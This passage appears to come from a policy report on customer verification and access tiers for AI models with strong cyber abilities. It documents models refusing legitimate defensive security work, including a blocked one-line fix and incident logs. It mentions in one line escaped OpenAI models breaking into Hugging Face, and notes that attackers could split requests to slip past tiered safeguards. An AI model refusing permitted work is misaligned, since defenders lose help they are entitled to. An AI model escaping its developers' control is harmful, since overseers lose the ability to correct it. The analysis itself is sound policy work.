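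**Detection** means that the hackers still try but the developer notices. Developers could publish the time from the first malicious request to the closure of the account, and how many victims the hackers reached in between. Those figures would leave out operations that nobody found. Outside testers could fill part of that gap by running harmless imitation attacks through false accounts, with the developer's permission but without telling its investigators, and counting how many the investigators catch. The share caught would give an estimate of p, at least for attackers who behave like the testers.

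The best public evidence on total harm is thin. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and that an open-weight Mythos in April would probably have been "fine". By the end of the month, after a wave of serious software flaws, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, still largely held this view, but nervously, and pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. If he is right that good open-weight models have added only moderately to the harm, F may be lower than the laboratory tests suggest, and keeping state hackers off the closed models would be worth more. A few months of public reports can't settle this, because espionage often stays hidden for much longer.

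## Weighing the burden on legitimate developers and defenders

Customer checks burden honest users whether or not they deter anyone else. A security researcher loses time to refusals and applications, and may have to provide a passport. A small AI developer has to spread the cost of a verification system over far fewer customers than a large one does. Defenders outside the United States can lose access to a tool because of a U.S. government decision. Much of the evidence comes from complaints, which show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are.

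### Defensive work that models refuse

In November 2026 a software engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but Anthropic's safeguards then stopped the work. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer's blog post about it, objects to waiting days for an exemption, sending in ID and giving up any exemption from data retention. Anthropic's retention rule is a little more lenient than the post suggests, because companies with an exemption for its top models can keep it for internal work. But Anthropic tells users they don't need approval to patch known issues, so by its own standard it probably should not have blocked this fix.

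Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic expected the extra refusals to frustrate users, but accepted them so it could release the model's other abilities widely. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so many users still got an answer.

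The classifier that got Fable back online added to these false refusals. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied the problem more systematically, using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers authorise this work, so refusing a defensive request is almost always a mistake. The models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms. Part of the problem therefore seems to be how models react to vocabulary, which developers could address without knowing anything about the customer. Refusal rates may be different for professional defenders,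 such as a hospital's security team.

The best-documented case of a refusal during a real emergency is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. Hugging Face's staff first asked commercial models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, but the models blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours a job that usually takes days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

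Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says the switch delayed the response and that most organisations could not have switched at short notice. That seems right, since few hospitals keep a spare AI model and someone who can run it. Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare their own model before they need one, and did not treat the case as an argument against safeguards.

Approval reduces refusals but does not end them. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes complaints that the same request from a verified user may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. This matters because, as Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained, a tester often has to attack a suspected flaw to find out whether it can be reached in practice. The tester then repeats the attack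 to confirm that the patch works.

Some firms have moved bug-hunting and exploit development to models they run themselves. Crowdfense does this partly because an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars and the company does not want to send it to anyone, so it might keep the work in-house even if commercial models never refused. Crowdfense also trades in such exploits, and not everyone would call it a defender. Chris Thompson, who runs the firm RemoteThreat, complained more broadly that refusals push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models.

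Cisco Talos calls the time lost to refusals a "safety penalty" and advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse. If many teams published these rates, regulators could use them instead of anecdotes to compare developers.

### Waiting for approval and handing over ID

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. It has no target for Specialized Access. A testing firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs a further approval, which takes about a week, so it can expect to wait at least three weeks in total. To ease the wait, Anthropic gives applicants who qualify for a lower tier access to that tier while it reviews the rest of their application.

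These review times are tolerable for planned work but too long for an emergency. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals took over a company's cloud systems in three hours, so even a two-day review would be far too slow. Defenders therefore have to apply before they know they need access, which favours organisations with full-time security staff.

OpenAI gives no target. In *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, a thread on its user forum, one person reported a month of failed attempts and said others had been waiting for up to four months. Another's application had been failing since mid-July, before the system asked for an ID. Several posters had free accounts, which don't qualify under OpenAI's current rules. But one had cancelled a paid plan because it had become useless for security research, and others had the same trouble on paid plans, so some of the failures were probably technical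 faults. The thread can't show how common the failures were, because people who had no trouble have little reason to post there.

Neither company gives an approval rate on its program pages. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", but it did not estimate how often.

Some honest people can't qualify. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and refuses applicants under 18, although some talented bug hunters are teenagers. Identity checks also exclude researchers who publish under a pseudonym and don't want any company to know their name.

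The engineer's worry about leaked passports is reasonable. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Users can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. Investigators may also read verified users' conversations, so a developer could hold a copy of a researcher's passport along with client names and details of unpatched flaws.

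### Defenders outside the United States

The June 2026 ban on foreign users alarmed security managers in Britain. Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the software company IO, asked in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* what it means when a tool that a business depends on "can be switched off overnight". Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, contrasted the ban with chip controls, under which companies generally know the restrictions in advance. Her contrast is slightly overstated, since Nvidia also learned of some chip controls by letter.

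These complaints are mostly about future risk. None describes a hospital or bank that was broken into because of the ban, and Fable was back within three weeks. But the way access returned supports part of the concern. American organisations regained Mythos while Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign partners, so a power company in Ohio could have had the model while a British hospital that depended on it did not.

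American defenders also objected to the ban. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". So far this has proved too pessimistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic now offer vetted testers stronger cyber abilities than they did in June.

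Foreign organisations still depend on American decisions. A European payment network that wanted Anthropic's Specialized Access would need to satisfy the American government as well as Anthropic. The British government may also know less about the newest models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute would not be able to test new models from either company. British officials would then have to advise hospitals on those models without their own test results.

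The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expects such restrictions to drive other countries away from American models. Its *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a European Commission plan to promote home-grown AI and a British plan, backed by arms companies such as BAE Systems, to build a "fully sovereign" model. Building a competitive model takes years, so many countries will probably turn to open-weight models first. Singapore's national program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If a foreign bank switches to an open-weight model, the US government can no longer cut off its access, and American developers lose a legitimate customer.

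### Costs that depend on a company's size

Verification costs small developers more per customer, because much of the cost is fixed. A company needs software, lawyers, secure storage for documents and staff to review applications, however few customers it has. Suppose these cost $2 million a year and each check costs another $5. A developer with a million customers would pay $7 per customer, while one with 10,000 would pay $205.

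The table compares this with two cheaper designs. In one, the developer checks only the 5% of customers who want stronger cyber abilities. In the other, it pays an outside service $50,000 a year plus $8 per check. All the figures are invented.

| Design | Developer with 1 million customers | Developer with 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Check everyone in-house | $7 million ($7 per customer) | $2.05 million ($205 per customer) |
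| Check 5% in-house | $2.25 million ($2.25 per customer) | About $2 million ($200 per customer) |
| Check everyone through a shared service | $8.05 million ($8.05 per customer) | $130,000 ($13 per customer) |

Limiting checks to risky customers saves the large developer about two-thirds of its costs and the small one about 2%, so a lawmaker who did this to help small companies would mostly help large ones. The shared service cuts the small developer's costs by 94%, but the large developer pays less by running its own checks.

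High fixed costs can protect established companies from competition. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that requiring government approval for new models would have this effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb compliance costs more easily than a start-up can. Lyons adds that economists were less surprised than most when OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. The article gives no figures, and the laws on AI developers are too new to test its prediction. The same argument applies to customer checks if small companies have to build their own systems.

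Start-ups can buy identity checks instead of building their own, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do from Persona. Investigation is harder to outsource, because an outside firm would need to read customers' requests and someone has to be available at night when an alert arrives. A small developer might find it cheaper to refuse security researchers or foreign customers, as banks have dropped small money-transfer companies.

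Thresholds can spare small developers the whole expense of compliance, but a hacker can then choose a developer below the threshold. That matters little if small developers sell only weak models, but a small company like Tern could sell a strong one, so an exemption should depend on what the model can do.

Customer checks also give developers power over companies that build on their models. OpenAI sells tools for finding and fixing flaws under the Daybreak name, and it refers companies that want to build Daybreak access into their own products to a separate partner program. A security start-up may therefore need permission from a competitor. The restriction has a security purpose, because OpenAI can't easily vet a start-up's customers. But OpenAI would benefit commercially from refusing too many partners, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it refused one out of caution or self-interest.

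Developers can pay some of the cost themselves. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to ask for subsidised access. The subsidy helps nonprofits that can't afford the model, but they still have to get through the application.

### Ways to lower the burden

**Risk tiers** ask for more proof only when a request could do more harm. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how a developer might sort requests without guessing at the user's intentions. It scores each request on five properties:

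- how much the answer would contribute to an attack;
- how much harm that attack could do;
- how much the answer would help a defender;
- how often legitimate users make such requests;
- how technically complex the task is.

Under this approach, a developer might answer anyone's common question about reading a server log, but ask for identification before writing a working exploit for hospital software. Hackers could still split an attack into requests that each score low on risk, and a permissive lowest tier would do little to prevent the misuse of weaker models.

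Exemptions for defensive work could go further. Governments eventually exempted researchers who report flaws from the controls on intrusion software. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado asks Congress to add similar protection for security testing, academic research and open-source development to the House bill on copying American models. An exemption for analysing malware would have let Hugging Face's investigators continue. But it could also have helped the Russian group that had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, because that also looks like malware analysis.

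A developer could avoid some of this difficulty by checking the target instead of the person, which would provide evidence of permission that an identity document does not. A website's owner can prove control of it by placing a code supplied by the developer on the server, as companies already do for their domains when they apply for a security certificate. The engineer with the one-line fix could have done this in minutes without showing a passport. The check would not work for someone who studies a product they don't run, and an intruder who already controls a server could pass it.

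Reusable credentials would let a researcher pass one check for several developers. At present, Anthropic's approval of one Claude organisation doesn't even carry over to another owned by the same company. But a single verifier's mistake would let an impostor in everywhere the credential is accepted, or might shut an honest person out of all those places. A credential could protect privacy by proving only that its holder is an accredited tester, without giving a name, but investigators would then find it harder to connect one hacker's accounts at different companies.

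Published criteria save honest applicants from wasting time. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people denied access to a tier can do about it. Anthropic's list of accepted evidence makes its criteria fairly clear, but a newcomer would have to guess how to meet OpenAI's criterion about strengthening the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. An intelligence service can also use detailed criteria to learn what its front company needs. A developer can limit that problem by publishing the required documents but not the warning signs its reviewers look for.

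Appeals are the least developed part of these programs. In August 2026 OpenAI stated that Daybreak verification did not support "retries or appeals". By November it sometimes offered another attempt, but its support staff still could not override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic is more generous and lets refused applicants try again after seven days, but an applicant who doesn't know what went wrong may send the same evidence again. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, which could leave a tester unable to finish a job for a client.

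Letting refused applicants appeal might restore access to legitimate defenders but also admit more impostors. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of them impostors, and the developer wrongly refuses 3% of the honest applicants, or about 300 people, and correctly refuses 8 of the impostors. If appeals reverse 80% of the honest refusals but also let in 2 of the 8 refused impostors, about 240 defenders regain access and the number of impostors with access doubles from 2 to 4. That could be worthwhile for malware analysis but too risky for a model that can attack power grids. Developers could therefore offer a full appeal for the lower tiers and a more limited one for the top tier.

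An independent reviewer could see the evidence without revealing it to the applicant. Deadlines would also help, as long as missing one does not lead to automatic approval. Otherwise, hackers could get access by flooding the developer with applications. Anthropic's practice of granting a lower tier of access during a longer review seems a sensible model.

**Expiry** would remove a restriction once the ability it covers was widely available. Lawfare interprets the Five Eyes warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive abilities from malicious actors. If anyone can download a model that writes a particular kind of exploit, checking users of a closed model that can do the same mostly inconveniences honest people. Under a strict expiry rule, Anthropic would have had little reason to add Fable's extra classifier, because an open-weight model could already match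 what the bypass produced.

A regulator could test the best open-weight models every few months and lift identity checks on hosted models for tasks that the open-weight models perform about as well. This would give up some protection, because a hosted model is easier to use than one that a hacker has to install. Developers should keep monitoring use after the checks end. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, wants developers to make strong cyber abilities widely available with abuse detection and rapid response, and argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on monitored models. The Russian and Chinese groups that Anthropic caught used Claude despite the monitoring, which gave Anthropic a chance to find them.

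Defenders could also run their own models together. Cisco Talos suggests that the industry groups that already share warnings about hackers could jointly fund a model without outside restrictions. Hospitals could together afford a model that would be too expensive for one hospital, and no foreign government could switch it off. The members would have to agree on rules and watch for misuse by their own staff. They would also all need the same machines at once during an attack on the whole sector.
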